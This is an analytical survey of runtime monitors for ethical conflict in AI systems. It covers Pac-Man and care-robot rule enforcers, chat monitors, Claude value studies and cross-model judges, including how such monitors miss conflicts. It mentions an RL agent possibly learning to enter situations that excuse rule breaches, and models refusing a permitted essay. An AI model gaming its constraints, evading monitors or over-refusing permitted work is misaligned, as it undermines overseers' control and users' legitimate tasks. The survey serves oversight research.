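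Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have. It acknowledges that training shapes how Claude describes itself, that the company has a commercial incentive in what it trains, and that Claude's reports about its own workings may be inaccurate. Anthropic says it wants to avoid Claude masking negative states, but it also asks for discretion at work, which might mean not mentioning minor reactions unless someone asks. That rule is reasonable for an office assistant, but it makes silence hard to interpret. Some internal states may also never show in the output.

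Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, makes a more hostile version of the point. CBS News quotes him as saying that Anthropic is effectively "training Claude that it may be conscious". If he is right, Claude's expressions of distress are partly a product of that training. They could still serve as an alarm if they reliably accompanied abuse, but this would need testing.

Frequent requests for help also tire the people who answer them. Suppose a hospital has 20 robots that each make 200 decisions a day, and 4 of these 4,000 decisions involve a real conflict. A detector that catches all four but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will send about 44 requests a day, 40 of them needless. At three minutes each, the needless requests take up two hours of staff time a day, and staff may start approving requests unread. The available evidence is indirect. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could also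 end conversations, either because an automated classifier fired or because its instructions required it. Users complained that this happened too often, but they were customers, not staff whose job was to answer requests.

### What a useful request contains

The best reply to these objections is that an agent asking for help can describe the problem. It can tell a supervisor, for example, that the patient is in pain and the rules forbid the painkiller, and the supervisor can immediately start deciding what to do. A rise in processor use may suggest that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the problem.

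A robot's description of its situation may be wrong, but a supervisor can check much of it, for example by looking at a camera picture when the robot says a door is locked. The supervisor has no comparable way to check a robot's statement that it feels torn, so requests for help should rely on facts about the situation.

Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should preferably raise concerns, seek clarification or decline a task rather than take drastic independent action. The reasons given are that Claude often lacks context, cannot always verify what people tell it, and may be the target of deliberate deception. Ideally it should do this before the task starts, as a surgeon with concerns should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through.

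These reasons also suggest what the person answering needs to know. If the rescue vehicle's assigned victim is inside a hazard zone, its request should contain:

- the task and who set it (rescue John, on the dispatcher's order);
- the requirements that conflict, with the facts behind each (John is in a smoke-filled area that the vehicle may not enter);
- the options and their likely results (driving in reaches John in 12 time units, and staying out leaves him there);
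- what the agent could not check, such as whether another crew is already on its way;
- what it has already begun, and whether stopping now would do harm;
- a picture or extract from the log, so that the dispatcher doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary;
- how long the dispatcher has to answer, and what the vehicle will do if no answer comes.

Designers have to settle the last item before the agent goes into use, because the agent sometimes can't get an answer. Rob, the care robot, faced a conflict because its wireless connection was down, and it would have needed the same connection to ask for help. A second channel, such as an alarm that a neighbour can hear, might bring somebody to the patient. If nobody comes, Rob still needs a rule for what to do about the painkiller.

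## Checking written rules while the agent runs

A rule for Rob's painkiller would help a monitor as well as Rob. Workload, hesitation and requests for help are indirect evidence of a conflict between norms, and each needs interpretation. If designers write an agent's norms in a formal language, a program can work out which available actions each norm forbids. When the norms together forbid every available action, the program can report a definite conflict. The calculation is exact, but its result depends on the written norms and the facts the program receives.

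### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached such a program to an agent that plays Pac-Man. The agent had learned to play by reinforcement learning, that is, by trying out moves and receiving points for the results. In each position it estimates how many points each possible move will eventually bring and picks the move with the highest estimate, using no representation of norms.

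Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. He gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 for each step and 500 for running into a ghost. Two power pellets make the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" version forbids eating ghosts. This lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370, so an agent that has learned to maximise points will tend to break the rule.

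The supervisor intervenes before the agent chooses. At every step it receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and a list of possible moves (north, south, east, west or stop). It removes the forbidden moves, and the agent takes the best remaining move. Arkin's governor, by contrast, checked an action after the robot had proposed it.

The norm forbids eating ghosts, but the agent can only choose which direction to move. Neufeld and colleagues connect the two with "constitutive norms", which specify what counts as what. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and is in the cell to the north or one step away from that cell. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules, combines this with the ban on eating ghosts to derive that Pac-Man must not move north. The supervisor forbids any move that could end with an eaten ghost, even though the ghost might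 move away first.

The supervisor uses a "defeasible" logic, in which a conclusion normally holds but a stronger rule can override it. Designers can therefore add exceptions to the norms or rank them without rewriting the rest. The method does not depend on one theorem prover. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version with a different reasoning program, which also ran for 1,000 games.

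### When no action complies

Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost close by on each side. He could eat a ghost by moving either way, or by standing still, because a ghost may walk into him. The prover forbids all three options, so he has no permitted action.

The set is also empty if the norms contradict each other, for example by both requiring and forbidding a move north. The vegan norms are all prohibitions, so they can't contradict each other in this way, and an empty set always means Pac-Man is trapped.

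In a longer article, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) prove that Pac-Man can be left without a permitted move in only two kinds of position: a cell with two exits and a ghost near each, or a dead end with a ghost at the only exit. He always has a permitted move at a junction, because two ghosts cannot block three exits. The proof works because the maze is small and its rules are fully known, whereas nobody could list every position a care robot might get into.

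Between two ghosts, Pac-Man must spare the blue ghost and must also spare the orange one, and no move is sure to satisfy both requirements. In the dead end only one ghost is involved, so a single requirement has become impossible to guarantee and no two requirements conflict. The set of permitted actions is empty in both positions, so a monitor that is supposed to detect ethical conflict should also record which norms ruled out each action.

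Some conflicts between duties never produce an empty set of actions. If Rob's designers ranked relieving severe pain above obtaining permission, the theorem prover would derive that Rob should give the drug. Because an action would remain, the supervisor would raise no alarm. However, the prover keeps a log that labels each rule as applied, discarded or defeated. A monitor could find the conflicts that a ranking had settled by searching this log for norms defeated by a stronger norm.

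The supervisor can also miss a breach because it lacks a fact when it decides. In a "vegetarian" version of the game, Pac-Man may eat any ghost except the blue one. In one game, Pac-Man stepped onto a power pellet just as the blue ghost moved into the same cell. The ban did not apply to the move because the ghost was not yet scared. Eating the pellet scared the ghost, and the game then counted it as eaten. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent whose circumstances change after it has committed to an action that seemed acceptable.

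The supervisor also gives some evidence on whether conflict shows up in a computer's workload. In the vegan games, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average for an ordinary check. When no action complied, finding the least bad one took another 45.6 milliseconds on average. Conflict takes extra computation here because the designers built a separate procedure for it. But the slowest ordinary check took 97 milliseconds, so a monitor based only on timing would sometimes raise a false alarm.

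### Choosing the least bad action

When no action complies, the supervisor takes each possible action in turn, assumes that it is obligatory, and runs the prover again. It then calculates

score = number of norms applied − number of norms defeated

and lets the agent choose among the actions with the highest score. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, an Indian philosopher of the seventh century, who held that a norm should conflict with as few others as possible.

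The score counts norms without weighing them. Suppose giving Rob's patient the painkiller would break two rules, one about permission and one about recording each dose on a central system, while withholding it would break only the duty to relieve pain. A simple count favours withholding the drug, however severe the pain is. If an engineer merged the two rules into one, the options would tie, so the choice can depend on how the engineer divides up the norms.

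Designers can get more control by adding rules that apply only after a breach. Neufeld and colleagues tried one that requires Pac-Man to stand still if it eats a ghost. They applied it to a recorded position with a scared ghost to the east and another around a corner to the northwest. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only standing still.

Each time the set is empty, the supervisor saves a report with the time and the state of the game. Unlike Winfield's ethical black box, it therefore flags the episodes worth examining. The researchers used these reports to identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and they wrote a norm that kept it away from them.

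### Violations and scores

The 2022 article reports batches of 1,000 games with an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| No eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| No eating the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| No eating ghosts, no entering power-pellet cells | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
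| No eating ghosts, no entering the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The plain ban reduced the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to about 43, and Pac-Man won almost as often as before. The average score fell by about 400 points, mostly because Pac-Man no longer collected points for ghosts. In the 2021 tests, a ghost-hunting agent under the same ban ate no ghosts, but it played only 100 games and had trained for less time. Another agent, which had learned to avoid all ghosts, still ate about three in its 100 games under the ban.

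The last two rows show that an agent can comply perfectly and still do its task badly. To keep Pac-Man out of traps, the researchers banned it from the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. The agent's learned preferences did not account for the new ban, so it kept favouring a direction that the supervisor had removed, and sometimes stood still until a ghost caught it. The wider ban also put some of the food out of reach, which made winning impossible. A monitor that counted only violations would rank these two agents highest. A monitor for a care robot would also need to measure whether patients still get their meals and medicine.

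In another test, Neufeld and colleagues lifted the ban for the rest of a game once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. They believe that the extra points affected the agent's learning and led it into more positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. This would be a serious problem with agents that go on learning, because they could learn to get into the conflicts that excuse a breach. However, the evidence is weak, because if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 43 and 55 more than a fifth of the time.

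Neufeld and colleagues suggest withholding the reward for any result of a violation. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) takes a related approach, using the supervisor during training as well as during play. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) improves these techniques and examines which sets of norms they can and cannot handle.

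### Rules with exceptions

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called SLEEC@run.time. Its example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals. Telling a care robot how to treat a tired patient is much harder than banning a computer character from eating ghosts.

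SLEEC stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". Townsend and colleagues introduced the rule format in 2022 to turn broad principles such as dignity into instructions for a machine. A SLEEC rule has a default and any number of exceptions:

IF C₀ THEN O₀

UNLESS C₁ IN WHICH CASE O₁

UNLESS C₂ IN WHICH CASE O₂

Each C is a condition and each O is an obligation. A rule can also be limited to a certain setting, such as mealtimes, and an obligation can have a delay or a deadline.

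The exercise rule applies during training. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute. There are three exceptions:

1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages the patient.
2. If it has already done so, it asks on its screen how the patient wants to continue.
3. If the patient has physical problems from the exercises, it announces that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

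Later exceptions take priority over earlier ones, but only if the earlier conditions also hold. The robot has to carry out obligation Oᵢ when

C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁

This reading comes from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024), which translates SLEEC rules into classical logic. For a patient who is not exercising, the reading gives the following results.

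| Fewer repetitions than expected | Already encouraged | Physical problem | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Encourages the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks the patient on the screen |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

If a patient completes every repetition and then sits down with a sharp pain in the knee, the robot follows the rule by waiting a minute and showing the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not call a nurse when a patient merely lacked motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary software. This only works if that software takes precedence in an emergency, but they describe obligations from the ethical rules as overriding tasks that the robot has already planned.

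The mealtime rule has a similar gap, which the paper does not discuss. If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot gives a reminder. The rule has exceptions for a patient who is asleep, in REM sleep, or at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in that order. Under the same order of priority, the robot alerts a nurse about hypoglycaemia only if the patient is asleep and in REM sleep. A patient who is awake, at risk and not ready to eat gets a reminder, although the designers presumably wanted the robot to alert a nurse.

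### Three regions

De Sanctis and colleagues divide the situations that the robot can be in into three regions:

- In the ethics-respectful region, the robot's behaviour meets the ethical criterion. In practice this means that no SLEEC rule is triggered, provided that the rules are complete.
- In the ethics-critical region, the behaviour may be unacceptable, but the robot can correct it. At least one rule is triggered, and carrying out the obligation brings the robot back to the respectful region.
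- In the ethics-disregarding region, the behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back. The robot may have no rules, its rules may leave something out, or it may fail to carry out an obligation.

The robot can enter the ethics-critical region when there is no ethical conflict. For example, a patient who rests for a minute after completing an exercise triggers the default part of the exercise rule, which puts the robot in the region. An alarm based on this region would go off many times in every session.

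The boundary between the respectful and disregarding regions is harder to monitor. If the rules don't cover a situation, none of them is triggered, and the software's output is the same as when everything is fine, so someone outside the system has to notice the harm. Failing to carry out an obligation is the only one of the three ways into the disregarding region that a monitor could readily detect from the robot's own records.

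Most conflicts in this approach come up before the robot goes into use. The designers look for clashes between principles and settle each one with an "unless" clause or a new rule. They also list obligations that exclude each other, such as opening and closing the door, and run simulations with random inputs to check that the rules never require both at the same time.

The designers' notes could still support a monitor for the conflicts the designers foresaw. For each clause, the notes list the principles it serves and those it sacrifices. For example, asking patients how they want to continue supports their autonomy and dignity but partly sacrifices their training. If the robot logged each use of a clause that sacrifices a principle, staff would have a record of when these conflicts occurred and which principles the rules favoured. De Sanctis and colleagues use the notes to explain the rules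 and do not propose such a log.

### From a missed repetition to a word of encouragement

Suppose the robot expects ten repetitions and the patient stops after seven. SLEEC@run.time handles this in three stages.

The first component, the monitor, gets the count from the robot's own perception software. It converts this into a yes-or-no condition, "fewer repetitions than expected", and sends the change to the enforcer.

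The enforcer passes the new condition to a program that runs all the rules together as an "abstract state machine", a formal model that describes the current conditions and determines which values change next. Here the patient isn't exercising, did too few repetitions and hasn't yet received encouragement, so the model returns the obligation to encourage the patient.

The executor translates this obligation into tasks, such as speaking a sentence, and requests them from the robot. The robot's software waits until it is in a stable state where a change is safe, then carries out these tasks instead of what it had planned. If the patient still doesn't continue, the next run of the model returns the obligation to ask on the screen, because the condition "already encouraged" now holds.

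The monitor component only collects and translates information. The enforcer produces the verdict and selects the response, so the system goes well beyond monitoring. A hospital that wanted only monitoring could leave out the executor and send the enforcer's results to a log or a nurse.

### The evaluation

The scenario has nine rules. Four academic experts reviewed them in separate interviews, and the researchers revised the rules as the interviews progressed. Prompted by one expert, they added a rule that the robot encourages patients who complain of being tired, unless they prefer to exercise in silence. The experts disagreed about whether withholding a patient's data without consent serves autonomy or follows the law. Two favoured autonomy and one favoured the law, and the researchers adopted the legal view.

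All four experts work in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC rules, so they were well qualified to find an ambiguous clause. But a physiotherapist or a patient with diabetes would be more likely to ask what happens when someone finishes an exercise in pain.

For the main test, the researchers generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions. Each case came with a ground truth, the obligations that the rules required. The system returned obligations that matched the ground truth in all 750 cases.

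Obligations arrived an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a simulated change in conditions, with a maximum of 104. That is fast enough for a robot that speaks to patients, but a car travelling at 100 km/h would cover almost three metres in the slowest case. Running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average, and preparing messages and passing them between programs took most of the rest.

To test how the system handles more rules, the researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets, from 10 rules with 2 clauses each to 60 rules with 20 clauses each, and ran 50 cases on every set. The running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled it. This matters little at present because current rule sets are small. The care robot's nine rules have 23 clauses. The largest published example has 39 rules for a car, and an artificial set of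 about that size took around 15 milliseconds.

The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. The robot showed an exercise on its screen and, under the second exception, asked the user how to continue. The demonstration shows the software can control a real robot, though it covered only one rule. The prototype did not implement delays or deadlines, which the exercise rule needs for its one-minute rest.

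### What the 750 matches establish

The test supports the claim that the software does what the rules require when it receives correct information. This is narrower than De Sanctis and colleagues' conclusion that the system is effective at enforcing ethical principles. The test is still useful, because a mistake in translating the rules into code could easily go unnoticed. But it can't detect a bad rule, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves. For the awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia, the rules would require a reminder, so the test would count a reminder as correct.

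One of the published rules, for a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm, appears to contain a mistake. The robot should ask permission to leave the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it should do nothing. Taken literally, this means that the robot can ask only if it has already asked. The condition was probably meant to be "already asked", and the working code may have it right. But even if the code followed the printed wording, it could still match all 750 expected answers.

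Random cases also test some clauses much more than others. To reach the nurse alert in the exercise rule, a case must be set during training and meet four conditions. If a generator decided each condition by coin toss and set one case in four during training, only about 12 of 750 cases would reach that alert.

The test says nothing about perception, because the researchers supplied the conditions directly. They ran this part on a small wheeled robot to keep a real robot's perception from affecting the results. In practice, the robot would have to count repetitions with a camera and recognise that a patient is in pain. Suppose it judges each of the four conditions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. It then gets all four right in

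0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

or 81% of cases. A patient who needed the nurse would fail to get one almost a fifth of the time, even with flawless rule software. The project has published its code and test cases in GSSI Robotics' *Enforcing Ethics at Runtime in Autonomous Systems*, so another team could repeat the test with recordings of real exercise sessions.

### Incomplete and changing rules

De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may be incomplete or wrong, that the experts' opinions were subjective, and that results from one controlled set-up may not apply elsewhere. The system also returns fixed obligations. The researchers would like to combine these with planning and let patients negotiate what the robot does.

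*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* makes a more general objection to systems that fix their ethical rules at design time, because people's ethical preferences differ, change with the situation and may conflict. SLEEC@run.time partly addresses this by letting experts upload new rules while the robot is working, and different patients could have different rules. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) instead have the program itself switch between behaviours as the context changes. But somebody still has to discover that the old rules no longer fit, because the software can't report a need that none of its conditions describes.

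The same limit applies to agents that check themselves. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, builds the checks into the agent's own program, which monitors only the aspects that a designer considers relevant. Some of her rules allow or block an action according to the agent's context and role. For example, a player may shoot an enemy in a video game, but in real life only a police officer may shoot a suspected criminal, and only in extreme cases. Other rules state what must stay true over a period, how often the agent should check it, and how to repair a violation. For instance, an agent checks every ten minutes that an office is between 19 and 21 degrees, and adjusts the temperature if it isn't. Checking at intervals keeps the extra work small, but the agent can miss a violation that starts and ends between two checks. With a ten-minute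 interval, it has only a 20% chance of catching a violation that lasts two minutes and starts at a random time. Costantini recommends checking more often or setting a stricter limit, so that the agent reacts before it reaches the real limit.

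## Judging conversations from outside

Costantini's checks run inside the agent's program. A company that rents a chatbot for its website may have no access to that program, but it can read every answer the chatbot gives. A conversation monitor can work from this text alone, and it can check a human employee in the same way.

### A monitor for customer-service chat

*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that checks customer-service chat against a company's code of ethics. Such codes contain principles like honesty and confidentiality, which are too abstract to apply directly to a reply and sometimes conflict. The prototype therefore starts with a few general rules and learns more specific ones from examples that a human expert labels.

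Six small programs, or agents, work in a fixed order:

1. The client agent passes on the customer's question.
2. The chatting agent shows it to whoever is answering (in the prototype, an employee at a keyboard) and sends back the reply.
3. The text extractor copies the reply.
4. The translator turns it into a logical statement.
5. The ethical evaluator looks for a verdict.
6. The monitoring agent notifies the chatting agent of the verdict.

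In the researchers' example, a customer asks about the features of ProductX and gets the answer that it is environmentally friendly. This is irrelevant to the product, and the researchers count irrelevant appeals to a sensitive slogan as manipulation. The translator produces the statement environmentally_friendly(productX). The evaluator already has a fact that classifies this statement as a sensitive slogan, and it has learned this rule:

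unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V)

The sign ":-" means "if", and "not relevant" is true whenever the program cannot show that the slogan is relevant. The program has no information about relevance here, so it concludes that the answer is unethical. The output also includes the reason for the verdict. *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS*, a longer account of the same system by Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, explains that the evaluator shows both on screen.

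The customer has already received the answer by then, so the employee can only correct it in a later message. The researchers suggest that the evaluator could eventually check answers before they go out and block some of them, which would be enforcement.

If the evaluator has no rule about slogans yet, it returns no verdict and starts a learning module. An expert labels the exchange as unethical, supplies background facts and describes the form a rule may take. A learning algorithm then finds a rule that fits the example, and the evaluator is run again. This method, inductive logic programming, can work with few examples and produces rules that people can read.

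Because the rule is readable, its weaknesses are easy to find. It refers to the answer but not to the question, so if another customer asks whether ProductX is environmentally friendly, a truthful "yes, it is environmentally friendly" would get the same verdict. Somebody could add the fact that the slogan is relevant, but that would clear the slogan in every conversation, including the original one. The rule also doesn't test whether the claim is true. A false alarm like this would not trigger learning, which starts only when there is no verdict.

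Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on a small set of similar examples and reported no error rates. The translator handles only simple sentences with a small vocabulary. The researchers could not find a large enough dataset, partly because privacy restricts access to such data, so they set up a website where people could submit real or invented cases. The example shows that the six agents work together, but not that they would recognise manipulation in ordinary chat. The system looks for wrongdoing, so it would record nothing if an employee felt torn between meeting a sales target and being honest, and then answered honestly.

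### Values in a week of conversations

A language model can read ordinary prose, so it doesn't need a hand-written translator. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude models to analyse a random sample of 700,000 conversations between users and Claude from one week in February 2025. One model first removed conversations that mainly called for facts, such as the capital of France, leaving 308,210 that required judgment.

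Another model then listed the values Claude expressed in each conversation, using one to four words for each. The researchers define a value as a normative consideration that guides a response, whether or not Claude states it. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". To protect users' privacy, the model listed their values only when they had stated them explicitly.

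The analysis found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's responses and 2,483 in users' messages. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, while three-quarters of Claude's values each appeared in less than 0.04%. The model also classified how Claude responded to the user's values:

| Claude's response | Share of the 308,210 conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
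| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% |

Reframing means accepting the user's concern but taking it in another direction. Strong resistance includes every refusal.

### Resistance as a sign of conflict

Resistance is a possible sign of conflict because the assistant holds back from what the user wants for the sake of something else, much like the conflicts between an agent and its user that the ETHICAA project described. The competing values are also easier to find in the text when the assistant resists. Huang and colleagues found that Claude shared a value with the user in 20.1% of supportive responses to users who expressed values, but in only 1.2% of strongly resistant ones. Claude also stated its principles more openly when it resisted or reframed than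 in supportive exchanges, where its values mostly remained implicit.

Strong resistance occurred mainly when users asked for harmful, explicit or unethical content, such as hacking techniques. A model may refuse such a request immediately, without any serious duty to weigh against refusing. Reframing was more common in conversations about mental health and relationships, where respect for the user's wishes can more plausibly conflict with concern for their wellbeing. A monitor for ethical conflict should therefore record reframing as well as resistance. Together they account for 12% of the conversations in this sample, or about 37,000, which is too many for people to read.

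A response classified as support can also involve a conflict between values. If a user asks for an advertisement that exaggerates what a product can do and the assistant writes it enthusiastically, the response counts as support even though the assistant has put helpfulness ahead of honesty. Huang and colleagues noticed that the classifier often labelled persuasive writing "strong support", because the task was to express the user's values convincingly.

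In a 2026 project, Anthropic let three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations each. Early results from a University of Oxford laboratory link refusal or disagreement by Claude with pushback from users. A monitor could use pushback as a second sign, though users also push back when a model gets something wrong. The association doesn't show whether the refusal or the pushback came first.

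### When models disagree

If several models have learned the same written principles but answer a request very differently, the principles may not settle how to answer it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took random pairs from the 3,307 values and had models write requests that forced a trade-off between the two. One was for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats.

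The researchers generated over 410,000 scenarios, reduced them to about 300,000 varied ones, and collected answers from twelve models by four companies. Claude 4 Opus then scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement score is

D = max(s₁, s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. Suppose five models score 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 on one value, and 3, 3, 2, 3 and 4 on the other. The standard deviations are about 1.83 and 0.63, so D is 1.83. This exceeds the threshold of 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models differ by three points or more. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

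To find out whether disagreement predicts breaches, Zhang and colleagues checked answers by five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published principles. Three models from different companies judged each answer by majority vote. An answer failed if they judged it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Set from which 1,000 scenarios came | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
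| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five models failed in 0.7% of the OpenAI scenarios with low disagreement and 9.7% of those with high disagreement.

Disagreement is therefore a fairly strong predictor that at least one answer fails, although very different answers are more likely to include a bad one anyway. It is more revealing when all five fail despite answering differently, because the principles may be impossible to satisfy together. For example, a user may ask for risky information that could have a legitimate research use. Providing it breaches a safety principle, but refusing breaches the instruction to assume good intentions, so the model, like the trapped Pac-Man, has no permitted move. However, at least one model passed in about 95% of the scenarios with high disagreement among the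 OpenAI models, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of such a conflict.

A monitor based on disagreement would also miss mistakes that all the models share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that the refusals breached OpenAI's principles, one of which is that no topic is off limits.

It is also unclear how often disagreement would falsely indicate an ethical conflict, because every scenario contained a trade-off by design. Running the check on live conversations would take about five times as much computation, since four more models would have to answer every message. The check is probably more useful before release, for finding principles that need rewriting.

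### One conversation or many

A verdict on a single conversation can come early enough to act on. The customer-service employee, for example, can correct the misleading answer before the customer buys anything. Statistics over many conversations usually come too late for that, but they can reveal changes that no single conversation shows.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations with three models in 20 languages and reduces 339 groups of values to four scales. On the scale from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one only about 61% of the time, so a single conversation is weak evidence of which model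 produced it. With 5,000 conversations from each model, however, the standard error of the gap would be only about 0.02, so the gap would be unmistakable.

Anthropic suggests measuring these profiles before and after a model's release to detect unexpected shifts. The same could be done with resistance. A monitor would need about 20,000 conversations from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in strong resistance from 3.0% to 3.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so a model could become less honest in some specific situation without moving much on any of them.

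An average can also shift because people bring different tasks. In *Values in the Wild*, Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5% of conversations, against 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in creative writing the rates were 7.9% for Opus and 10.5% for Sonnet, and in software development they were 0% and 0.3%. Opus resisted less in both of the tasks that Huang and colleagues compared, so its higher overall rate must come from other tasks or from a different mix of work. Anyone monitoring resistance should compare rates within the same type of task before reporting drift.

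Rare harms are difficult for both approaches. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. Its rates imply that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about a million false alarms a day, which would far outnumber the real cases, as with the hospital robots' requests for help. An analyst who wanted only the total could subtract the expected false alarms, but if the true false-alarm rate were 0.9% rather than 1%, the estimate would be off by about 100,000, more than the number of real cases.

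The two approaches can also support each other. Huang and colleagues found a few undesirable values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which each appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30. These values clustered around particular tasks and pointed to possible jailbreaks, which the researchers reported to Anthropic's safety teams.

### Can one model judge another?

The main objection to these methods is that the judge may have the same blind spots as the model it judges. In *Values in the Wild*, Claude models judged other Claude conversations. Training that makes Claude value helpfulness might also make it too ready to see helpfulness in a transcript. The July 2026 study has the same problem because, as The Decoder points out, Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was also one of the three models under study. Anthropic notes that the results match users' and staff members'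 impressions of the models, which is some outside support, though those impressions were not a controlled test.

Huang and colleagues had six people review the labels for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The reviewers accepted the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases and for the type of response in 90%. These figures are encouraging, but the reviewers saw the model's labels first, and people may accept a reasonable-looking label they would not have chosen themselves. The researchers also didn't measure how often reviewers agreed with one another.

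For a monitor that looks for resistance, the 90% is even less informative. Only 5.4% of the large sample involved resistance, so a classifier that never reported it could be right about its presence or absence in 94.6% of those conversations. If the 80 feedback conversations had the same rate, only about four would contain resistance, far too few to estimate how many such cases the classifier misses. However, much of the reviewers' difficulty was in separating degrees of support or resistance, and confusing mild with strong support would not affect this monitor.

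Judges from different companies are a partial remedy. In the stress test, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Any two judges agreed on about 72% of answers on average, but with these flagging rates they would agree on about 52% by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures the agreement beyond chance:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.42 is moderate. In the scenarios with high disagreement, all five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of cases when a majority of judges had to flag a failure, but in 49.4% when a flag from any one judge was enough.

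Zhang and colleagues found that most disputes came from different readings of the principles. One user wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the answer left them out without stating anything false. o3 rated the answer acceptable, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked the omission as a failure of factual accuracy. People might well disagree about this too, which limits the ground truth for any test.

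Comparing different judges can reveal mistakes that only some of them make, but not mistakes they all share. Finding shared mistakes requires people to label a random sample of conversations, including ones that no judge flagged, without seeing the models' verdicts. Where an independent measurement exists, checking against it is better still. METR, one of the groups in Anthropic's pilot, compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take with the times developers had actually needed, and found a correlation. No comparable measurement exists for ethical conflict. A judge that reads only the text also cannot detect a conflict that leaves no trace there, although measurements of the monitored model's internal activations might.

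### The privacy cost

A monitor that reads conversations may encounter details of illnesses, debts and failing marriages. In the user study *AI and My Values* (2026), 85% of participants were concerned about companies creating profiles of people's values. Monitoring the assistant produces some information about users' values as a by-product, because the judge must work out what the user wished for to apply a label such as "resists the user's wish". In the customer-service system, the monitor also observes the employee.

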